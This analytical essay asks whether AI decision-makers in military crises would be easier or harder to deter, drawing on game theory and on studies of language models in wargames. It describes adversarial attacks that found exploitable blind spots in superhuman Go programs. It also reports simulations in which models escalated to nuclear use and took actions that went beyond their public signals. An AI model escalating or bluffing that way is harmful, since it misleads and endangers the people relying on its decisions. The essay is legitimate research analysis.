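Few writers argue that machines making decisions themselves would be easier to deter. More often they argue that AI would better inform human decisions. Lonergan reasons that deterrence is more likely to fail when governments misperceive each other, so if AI helps them judge an adversary's capabilities and intentions, "it will be a boon for more effective deterrence", provided the algorithms are reliable and the data have little bias. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites other scholars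 who hope that AI could reduce the chance of misreading an adversary, or detect threats more reliably than older systems did. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) note in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* that military interest in AI builds on the assumption that it makes decisions faster, more accurate and less emotional. *New Technologies and Deterrence* is warier, and lists "superficially imposing rationality on political decisions" among the ways AI might affect deterrence.

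The argument is stronger in one respect for an AI that makes the decision itself than for one that advises a leader, because a leader can ignore an excellent analysis, while an AI with delegated authority acts on whatever estimate it produces.

### What steadiness is worth

Economists have a simple way to describe someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built a theory of games around such players in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In the version they used most, called the logit rule, mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. Applied to a threatened party, the rule is

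chance of restraint = 1 / (1 + exp(−kd))

Here d is the advantage of restraint over acting, and k measures consistency. If k is zero, the party is equally likely to choose either option. As k grows, the party becomes more likely to choose the better one.

With the values from the first section (B = 10, S = 2, C = 90 and full weight on the cost), acting is worth 10 − 100p on average and refraining is worth 2, so d = 100p − 8. If the target thinks the threat is 13% likely to be carried out, d = 5. If it thinks the likelihood is 3%, d = −5.

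| Consistency | p = 0.03 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.13 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| k = 1 | under 1% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

The column for p = 0.13 supports the optimists. The threat is strong enough to make restraint the better choice, but the erratic decision-maker still acts more than a quarter of the time, while the steady one almost never does. The gap widens over a long confrontation. If each makes ten such decisions, each independent of the others, the steady one has about a 94% chance of holding back every time and the erratic one about 4%. Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but a government that has to deter an attack every day for months would clearly prefer a steady opponent.

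In the column for p = 0.03, however, the threat is inadequate and has almost no effect on the steady decision-maker, which correctly works out that acting is worth the risk. The erratic one holds back 27% of the time, but it would hold back 17% of the time by mistake even with no threat. The weak threat therefore adds ten percentage points, compared with less than one for the steady decision-maker. A small country that relies on bluff, or on an ally's half-believed promise to defend it, might do better against a muddled human than against a machine that calculates well.

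A strong enough threat makes up for most of the inconsistency. At p = 0.30, even the erratic decision-maker holds back 99% of the time. A larger threatened loss has the same effect. If it rises from 90 to 900, the erratic decision-maker holds back 98% of the time even when it puts the chance of punishment at only 3%. This may help to explain why nuclear threats seem to have worked on fallible people. Zatsepina quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons made leaders cautious because they allow "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". So a machine's steadiness should add least to deterrence where the possible loss is enormous and obvious, and most in conventional disputes where a threat is only just sufficient.

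### When calculation removes caution

People also hold back because they don't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg used a thought experiment in 1961 to argue that many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when nothing suggests that the unknown mix is worse. Governments use this dislike of unknown odds when they keep their threats vague. Russia's 2024 statement of nuclear policy, which Zatsepina discusses, stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

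Suppose a vague threat leaves the chance of retaliation anywhere between zero and 14%, and a leader and a machine would each refrain from acting if that chance were above 8%. A nervous leader fixes on the 14% and refrains. A machine that treats every value in the range as equally likely uses the average, 7%, and acts. The machine hasn't made an error, but the threat's vagueness deterred only the leader. Designers could make the machine plan for the worst case instead, but it would then also yield to many empty threats.

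A little historical evidence suggests that better calculation needn't mean more caution. Shrivastava and colleagues cite John Emery's research on political-military wargames at RAND in the 1950s, which found that computer assistance could make play more rational but also increase the use of nuclear weapons. People still made the choices in those games, so the finding is at best weak evidence about how machines would decide.

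### Errors that steadiness would not fix

The Falklands case helps the optimists less than it first seems. In 1981, Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its naval patrol ship in the area. A calm analyst in Buenos Aires could have taken this as evidence that Britain didn't much care about the islands. Argentina's rulers may have wanted to believe that Britain wouldn't fight, but a machine given the same evidence might also have concluded that it wouldn't. A high k means only that the machine will act on its estimate of p, whether or not the estimate is right.

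A machine that learns from past cases could make some human errors more consistently than people do. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* recalls that in 1962, American aircraft went 38 days without photographing Cuba. CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, partly because it had never done anything like that before. A system trained only on historical data tends to make the same mistake. If a machine learned that a government had never carried out its threats, it might disregard the first one that the government meant.

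Some failures of deterrence may not have been errors. Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal in 1973. Stein argued that President Anwar Sadat knew Israel was militarily stronger but found it intolerable to leave the Sinai Peninsula in Israeli hands, so he planned a limited attack that his army could manage. In the formula, S, the value of the status quo, was very low. A steady machine with the same S would have attacked too.

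Critics have also questioned how often human deterrence fails. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989) that scholars who study crises mostly see cases in which deterrence was already in trouble, because a threat that works so well that nobody challenges it leaves no crisis to study. Case histories are therefore good evidence of how leaders go wrong, but they can't show how often, so machines may have less room to improve on people than the histories suggest.

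### Zatsepina's objection

Zatsepina applies Waltz's reasoning to AI and asks whether more of it would mean more stability. "Under current conditions, the answer is no," she writes. She accepts that AI could help in theory, but thinks this would require transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. She also points out that governments keep many nuclear near-misses secret. An AI trained on the public record would therefore lack much of the evidence about what restrains people, and its users might not notice.

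Her main concern is that states mean different things by deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence relies on the threat of a response, while the Russian concept also covers preventive action and can include a limited use of force. An opponent's system could therefore misclassify a small Russian warning strike as the start of a general war, and a steadier system would do so more consistently. Johnson worries about this kind of misreading.

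This is a good objection to the assumption that the machine reads the threat correctly, but it gives less reason to think people would read it better. Zatsepina herself reports that Western analysts already tend to assume Russian strategists think as they do. Her article is conceptual and doesn't measure whether software would misread Russian signals more often than those analysts. Engineers could at least train a system on Russian doctrine and test it on past cases, although an untested assumption would be harder to notice inside a model than in a memo that colleagues can dispute.

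### Do language models choose steadily?

The optimistic argument assumes a high k, which the language models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested in 2024 didn't obviously have. Five models, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and recommended a course of action to the American president in their own words. For each model, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, then repeated this process 20 times.

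They scored the difference between two answers from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in substance. All five models' answers varied by more than rewording could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

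Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model picks each word partly at random. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which has roughly the same effect as raising k. But the OpenAI models' answers still differed in substance at a temperature of 0.2. The researchers then set the temperature to zero, so that each model always took its top-rated next word, and rewrote the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still varied, and for most of the models they varied about as much as they had at 0.2.

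Sensitivity to wording is a harder problem for a threatener than randomness, because lowering the temperature doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent with k = 1 faces the adequate threat from the table, with d = 5, and that half of the possible descriptions of the crisis add 6 to d while the other half subtract 6. The agent will almost always hold back under the first half, but only 27% of the time under the second, for an average of 63%. That is worse than the erratic decision-maker's 73%, even though the agent is very steady under any given description. People are also sensitive to wording, so a fair comparison would have to measure this sensitivity in both people and machines.

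An important limit of the experiment as evidence about deterrence is that two answers can differ greatly and still agree on the point that matters to an opponent. The researchers print two GPT-4 answers with a difference score of 0.73, among the highest they recorded. One recommends withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other recommends spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing sailors to use flares and sound cannons. Both recommend going to the United Nations, and neither recommends an attack. An opponent trying to deter an attack would have succeeded either way, so the scores can't be converted into values of k.

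One result is mildly encouraging for a country making threats. After the opening scenario, the researchers told the models that an American ship had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and that China had either called for calm or declared that it wanted more control over Taiwan. All five models gave more uniform answers to these developments than to the opening scenario, and three were most uniform when China made its demand. The researchers suspect that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. A clear threat might also narrow the options, though the experiment didn't vary how credible or severe a threat was.

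All five models are now long out of date, and newer ones may be steadier. Progress in mathematics or programming doesn't settle whether they are, because developers can reward a model for solving an equation correctly, but a crisis has no known correct answer to reward.

More recent work suggests that the choice of model also matters. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS compared seven models' foreign policy recommendations in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Some, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemini, recommended escalation more readily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. A threat that deters one country's system could therefore fail to deter another's, even if both are perfectly steady.

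The instructions and material users give a model may matter as much as the model itself. In the simulations described in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, language models frequently escalated to nuclear use. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, making it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, and running the process hundreds of times under varying conditions. Escalation often stayed limited in his runs, and nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, not when its survival was at stake. His scenarios also differed from those in the King's study, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. His runs also produced a spread of outcomes, which suited his aim of exploring possibilities, but a rival trying to deter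 such a system would want it to be more predictable.

A model's behaviour can also change when a company updates it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. This evidence is old and concerns arithmetic, but it shows that a product's answers can change considerably while its name stays the same. Governments change too, but a rival can usually learn about an election or a coup from the news.

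### Why a rival may not learn the threshold

Even if a machine has a stable threshold, a rival has to infer it from what the machine does. Suppose a machine attacked after a rival threatened it with a loss of 40, then held back when the rival threatened a loss of 90. With the usual values for B and S, this would happen if the machine gave the losses full weight and saw an 8% to 16% chance that each threat would be carried out. It would also happen if the machine gave the losses a tenth of their weight and put each chance between 42% and 57%. The two possibilities call for different future threats. If the rival again threatened a loss of 90, and the machine thought this 20% likely to be carried out, it would hold back in the first case and attack in the second.

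A rival faces the same problem with a human leader, but it can study her speeches and conduct in earlier crises, and its officials know from experience roughly what people fear. A newly deployed system has no such record. A rival that obtained a copy of the underlying model would still need the instructions and data that the armed forces had added.

Governments also have good reasons to hide how their systems work. In an interview for *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021), Richard Pinch, a former adviser at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said that revealing capabilities would mean "educating the adversary" on what to watch for. The paper's interviews with officials and other experts were mostly about using AI to deter others, but a government would have the same reason to conceal how its own system responds to threats.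 According to AI Frontiers, AI capabilities are also much harder to assess than ships and warheads, which can be counted, and opposing military AIs will probably first meet in a real confrontation.

A rival may not know whether it is studying a machine. The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* describes a hypothetical in which the United States sends aircraft carriers towards China on an AI's recommendation, and Beijing can't tell how much of the decision came from the AI and how much from people. If an American admiral then overruled the AI and turned the carriers back after a Chinese warning, Beijing might mistake the admiral's caution for the AI's.

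A rival would at least learn more from each observation of a steady machine, because it wouldn't have to wonder whether the machine had acted on a whim. But it would learn the most from threats close to the threshold, and any that turned out to be too weak would fail to stop an attack. The machine's owners could avoid this risk by announcing the threshold, but then a rival would know exactly how far it could push.

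## How a predictable decision-maker can be exploited

A machine that is easy to deter can be a liability to the state that owns it. In the running example, a machine that gives full weight to the harm from punishment holds back once it puts the chance of punishment above 8%. A rival who knows this only has to convince it that the chance is 9%. The threshold is the same whatever the rival wants, so this threat would stop the machine from bombing a city, but also from sending supply ships to an island that belongs to its own side.

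A government that would almost certainly not fight over the island can still create a 9% risk, perhaps by moving a few missile boats nearby and issuing a vague warning. If the supply ships turn back, it can do the same to the next convoy.

### Chicken and the cost of a sober reputation

The dispute over the ships resembles the game of chicken, with giving way in place of swerving. The table uses values close to the earlier ones. Each cell gives the machine's result first and the rival's second.

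| | Rival gives way | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gives way | 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| Machine holds firm | 10, 0 | −90, −90 |

Each side does best by holding firm if the other will give way, and by giving way if the other will hold firm, so each wants the other to expect it to hold firm. If the machine estimates that the rival will hold firm with probability q, then holding firm is worth 10 − 100q on average and giving way is worth 2 − 2q. The machine gives way once q exceeds 8/98, or about 8%. A rival who knows this can collect 10 every time, even though the machine never makes a mistake.

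Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that it doesn't always help to seem "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself". One of his examples is a pedestrian who deters trucks by walking in front of them against the lights. This works because the drivers are careful. A truck programmed to brake for anyone would be even easier to stop.

Some leaders have tried to seem less careful than they were. In 1959, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, the tanks would burn and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling doubts that the American government could keep up such an act, because it has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy.

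But Schelling also thinks a responsible government can't guarantee that it will act with moderation. In October 1962, Kennedy threatened a full retaliatory response to any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. Schelling argues that even if Kennedy had promised a proportionate response, a single nuclear explosion in North America could have set off an all-out war. Soviet leaders had to allow for that risk whatever Kennedy said. A rival that learned an AI had backed down in thousands of tests might not allow for the same risk. The AI's owner would then lose some of the protection that human leaders have automatically.

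### Gains too small to answer

Predictability can also hurt an owner that uses its machine to threaten retaliation. Suppose officials authorise the machine to retaliate for any single loss above 20 points. A rival that knows the rule seizes a reef worth 19, then a fishing ground worth 19, and so on. After five seizures, it has taken 95 points without retaliation.

Strategists call this salami tactics, and people are vulnerable to it too. The blog Athenarium quotes Schelling's comparison with a child who tests his parents' rules about the water until they are calling to him not to swim out of sight and wondering what happened to their discipline. Still, a rival can rarely measure a government's patience precisely, because ministers may ignore three seizures and then fight over a fourth that is no larger.

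Designers could make a machine similarly unpredictable by choosing its trigger at random for each seizure, with every value between 0 and 40 equally likely. The average trigger is still 20, but a seizure of 19 now goes unanswered only 52.5% of the time, and the chance of five in a row going unanswered is about 4%. Making smaller seizures doesn't help the rival much. If it takes the same 95 points one at a time, its chance of avoiding retaliation throughout is still only about 9%.

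The random trigger has two drawbacks. Under the fixed rule, the machine would always retaliate for a seizure of 30, but with the random trigger it would fail to do so a quarter of the time. It would also retaliate 7.5% of the time for an accidental loss of 3, such as a damaged patrol boat.

A simpler repair is to make the machine add up its losses. The second seizure would bring the total to 38, and the machine would respond. Unlike the child's parents, software can keep a tally without getting used to each new loss. But the designers would have to choose what counts as a loss and how long each one stays on the tally. The rival could then wait for old losses to expire, or take something the designers had not listed.

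### Exploitability and randomness

Game theorists measure this kind of vulnerability most easily in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent can win against it, by playing the best possible reply, than against perfect play.

Suppose one patrol boat must guard two equally valuable harbours, and a raider succeeds whenever it picks the unguarded one. If the patrol always guards the northern harbour, a raider that knows this goes south and succeeds every time. If the patrol picks a harbour at random with equal probability, the raider succeeds half the time whatever it does, and no other patrol plan can do better. A plan's exploitability is how far the raider's best success rate against it exceeds that 50%, so the fixed plan scores 0.5 and the random one scores zero. If the patrol guards the north 70% of the time, the raider goes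 south and succeeds in 70% of attempts, which gives an exploitability of 0.2.

Studying the random plan doesn't help the raider, even if it can read the program's code, as long as it can't see each day's choice in advance. But the randomness also makes the patrol useless as a signal. A neighbour can't tell whether the boat's position means anything, which is a problem if the owner later wants to show restraint by moving it.

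### Blind spots in strong Go programs

A rival can use only the weaknesses it can find, but even very strong machine players can have weaknesses that a rival can find. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker trained against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and it could check how KataGo would respond to any position but couldn't see its internal settings.

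The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against this version. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

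The new attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo, which was running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took only about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo did better when it looked further ahead, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

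The attacker lost to amateur Go players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. An operator relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker's win rate dropped sharply, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against a newer KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The table shows how each defence performed against an attacker trained to beat it, with the defender looking far ahead.

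| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| More training from prepared positions, including rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and repairing the program | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Each attacker used some version of the ring, and people find all the versions easy to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer explained that there are combinatorially many ring situations. Learning to handle some of them evidently didn't teach the programs to handle the rest.

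The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at a moderate setting but only 4% at a stronger one. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the program.

Faster ways of finding weaknesses could therefore help defenders as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to find them without training an attacker. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports attacks that find weaknesses in fixed programs, and training methods that make programs more resistant to such attacks, though in much simpler games than Go.

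The KataGo results show that excellent average performance can hide a weakness that a bad player can exploit repeatedly. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had used the ring trick before. A human champion who fell for it once would probably be more careful in the next game, but a program that nobody retrains can keep losing the same way. KataGo was not weighing threats, though, so the results don't show that a military system would have a blind spot about ultimatums. A rival also couldn't play millions of practice wars against another country's command system unless it stole a copy or the system used a publicly available model.

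### Which language models were exploited?

Language models can have exploitable habits too, even if their wording varies between answers. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) studied these habits in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

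The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple test of deterrence because defecting always scores higher within a single round, but the other player can retaliate in later ones. If the other player cooperates until someone betrays it and defects from then on, cooperating with it is worthwhile only if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied that chance and told the models what it was. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten well-known fixed strategies and two language models. Over five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The models made 31,949 decisions in all and gave a written reason for each.

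The table covers the three tournaments that used the newer pair of models and changed only the chance of a match ending after each round.

| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies, Gemini / GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 / 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 / 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 / 0 |

Google's Gemini mostly cooperated when retaliation was likely and almost never when it wasn't, so it behaved like a party that threats can deter. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated however weak the threat was, which looks more like restraint than deterrence. In the harshest tournament, players with no reason to fear GPT-4o mini exploited its cooperation, and the model died out by the third phase.

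The models' written reasons help explain the difference. In a coded sample from that tournament, the possible length of the match came up in 146 of 148 reasons for Gemini, but in only 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. Even when its reasons included the 75% chance of the match ending, GPT-4o mini could still cooperate to build trust.

The elimination makes the gap look larger than it was. In the harshest tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but the rule for adding and removing copies magnified the difference. The researchers ran each condition only once, with small models that are now well out of date.

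A forgiving player sometimes did better than a less forgiving one. In the last tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after an opponent had betrayed it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. All three started with four copies. Claude finished with five, GPT-4o mini with three and Gemini with six. When matches were likely to continue for many rounds, forgiveness could restore a profitable partnership. Restraint worked less well for GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, in the nuclear crisis games described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). It was mostly passive in games without a deadline and won none of them.

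### Secrecy and variety

If the machine's rules never change, keeping them secret protects its owner only until a rival tests them. In the seizure example, suppose the trigger is fixed but the rival knows only that it lies between 0 and 40. The rival's first seizure of 19 has a 52.5% chance of going unanswered. If it does, the rival has learned that 19 is safe and can take 19 four more times. The chance of five unanswered seizures is also 52.5%, compared with 4% when the machine draws a new trigger for each seizure.

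A rival can also practise on a system it has and use what it learns against one it doesn't have. When Wang and colleagues tried their ring attacker unchanged on two other strong Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Understanding why the attack worked was more useful than copying its moves. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time. Other people used the trick against more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

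Using several different models should make an attack less likely to work on all of them, provided they don't share the same weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues tried a new type of neural network, but it had the same weakness as the old type. They suspect the cause is the training method, in which a program mostly plays against itself. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports more encouraging results for defenders. Six programs with different defences each faced 432 attackers, and the attackers that did the most damage to one defence were mostly different from those that did the most damage to another.

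If different systems guard different parts of a border, however, this variety means the rival can push where the most compliant one is in charge. The owner could keep reassigning the systems at random, but would then be relying on unpredictability rather than variety.

### How much unpredictability can deterrence bear?

According to an article from the History News Network (HNN), pretending to be irrational can be a rational bargaining tactic because the other side can't be sure what will happen next. A machine would not have to pretend, because its designers could program it to hold firm in the game of chicken 10% of the time, whatever the rival threatened. A rival who knew this would gain nothing on average by holding firm, because a 90% chance of gaining 10 balances a 10% chance of losing 90. Giving way would be worth 1.8 on average, so the rival would do better not to challenge the machine.

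If the rival didn't know about the 10%, or didn't believe it, each confrontation would carry a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Over ten confrontations, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 65%.

The 10% would also apply to threats that the machine ought to heed. Even a completely credible threat from a neighbour that wanted only to protect its capital would fail one time in ten. The neighbour might then decide that destroying the machine was safer than trying to deter it. Removing the machine's ability to yield would end the bullying altogether, but then no warning could stop the machine.

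To be deterred, however, the rival needs to know only the odds of retaliation. Suppose the owner announces the random trigger from the seizure example. A seizure of 10 then has a 25% chance of bringing retaliation, and a seizure of 20 has a 50% chance. If retaliation would make the rival lose more than 40, any seizure of 40 or less leaves it worse off on average, even if it keeps what it takes. Under the fixed rule, the rival could seize 19 without retaliation, however severe the retaliation for seizing 21 would have been.

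A computer can follow announced odds of escalating more faithfully than a cabinet can, but officials would have to defend those odds in advance. Voters might more readily forgive a president who lost her temper in a crisis than one who had approved a program with a known chance of starting a war over a damaged patrol boat.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that keeping an enemy guessing may have some deterrent value. But he expects crises involving AI to resemble a game of chicken with several players, in which speed, false information and technical failure create risks that nobody chose, and he concludes that these risks outweigh any bargaining benefit. By his own account, the argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate. It is still a good reason to keep added randomness away from nuclear weapons,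 where one bad random choice could do more harm than the benefits of many successful bluffs could offset.

The owner could make the machine's response depend on the demand instead of on chance. The machine might cancel an attack when a rival credibly threatens punishment, but refuse to give up territory or stop supplying its own side under the same threat. A rival could then still deter it from attacking, but would find it harder to blackmail. However, a rival can present almost any demand as self-defence. If supply ships carry missiles as well as food, the two governments will disagree about whether turning them back is a concession or just refraining from a threat, and the machine's designers will have had to decide in advance which it is.

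## What language models do when threatened in simulated crises

Researchers have placed language models in simulated crises, where a rival government threatens force and the model decides how to respond. In one such simulation, which Payne published in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*, nuclear threats rarely made the models back down. But the game's rules and instructions discouraged backing down, and one of the models has behaved very differently in other tests, so the result may not mean that language models would be hard to deter.

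### How Payne's game worked

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army. Payne loosely based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

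On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intended action and the action it would actually take. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the next turn.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps. They read a description of each step but did not see its score.

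| Score | Steps |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of limited nuclear attack |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities and preparations for a full strike |
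| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Each nuclear step had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the software replaced the model's choice with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintentional.

After each turn, the software moved territory towards the side that had chosen the higher step, and it moved more when the gap between the two sides' steps was bigger. A side that got five points ahead won immediately. Otherwise, whoever was ahead at the time limit won.

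### How the models responded to threats

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest being signals, where he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. After actual nuclear strikes or more severe actions, they de-escalated 18% of the time, although a table in the paper's appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate after explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (77 of 285, or 27%).

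No model chose any of the eight concessions, though a model that was losing might fight less hard. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of actions.

These results mostly measure compellence, so they are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. Payne counted a threat as effective only if the opponent reduced what it was already doing, which is harder to achieve than deterrence against human leaders too. Suppose Alpha warns that it will use nuclear weapons if Beta does, and Beta keeps fighting with tanks. The warning may have kept Beta from using nuclear weapons, as Alpha wanted, but Payne's count puts it among the 73% after which the opponent held steady or escalated.

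The tournament also had no matched condition without nuclear threats, so its figures can't show whether threats made opponents more or less likely to de-escalate. A 25% de-escalation rate would mean that threats helped considerably if opponents would otherwise have de-escalated on 10% of turns, but that threats made things worse if they would otherwise have done so on 40%.

Payne reports that the few successes came from models that had already shown they would act on their threats, as the formula predicts. But he also argues that credibility can speed up escalation. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The games also used different scenarios, so they are weak evidence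 of credibility's effect.

The models also gave one another little reason to expect that yielding would keep them safe. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At escalation scores between 200 and 500, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time, so a rival that took those signals as the limit of what Claude would do would usually have been wrong.

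Accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, further weakened any assurance. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintentional, even though the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so, and rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### What the 95% figures mean

Accounts of the study have attached the number 95% to different things. At least one side made a nuclear signal in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 95% of them. Payne also reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of games. Such weapons are for battlefield targets rather than cities. The rates for individual models were lower:

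| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling in its headline. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* is also right about how many games included a strike, but its headline could give the impression that the models usually destroyed each other's cities. They reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

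Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time in response to nuclear signals, threats and use combined, and less often after actual use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) incorrectly gives 25% as the rate after actual use.

### Why the models had little reason to concede

In Payne's game, unlike in a real crisis, a threat could gain territory even if the opponent wasn't intimidated. In the match between two copies of Claude, one was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent chose a milder nuclear threat, and it won. Under the rules, the opponent lost territory without deciding to yield, which is more like brute force than coercion.

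The game also ended as soon as one side won, so an escalation large enough to win brought no retaliation. A real country that had lost a disputed province would still have its missiles and could use them. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory rather than on how many people had died.

One rule favoured nuclear use, although Payne included it to reflect the importance of the line between conventional and nuclear war. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon.

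Payne's instructions also gave the models further reasons to stand firm. In one scenario, allies were watching and would defect if the leader looked weak. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership, much as it did for the cornered rulers Goemans studied. Beta's leader had also staked his reputation on challenging the international order. Payne was asking the models to imitate people with audiences and lives to protect, though a machine might have neither.

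One scenario also removed the assurance. In it, models read that the enemy might launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model's decision to attack after reading this is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat that it can escape by holding back.

Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting steered the results. He replies that all three models played both Alpha and Beta, and that their styles stayed recognisably different. This is a good reply to the claim that the instructions determined every move. But every game included those instructions, so the study doesn't show how aggressive the models would have been without them. It is therefore better evidence that models differ from one another than that models in general are hard to intimidate.

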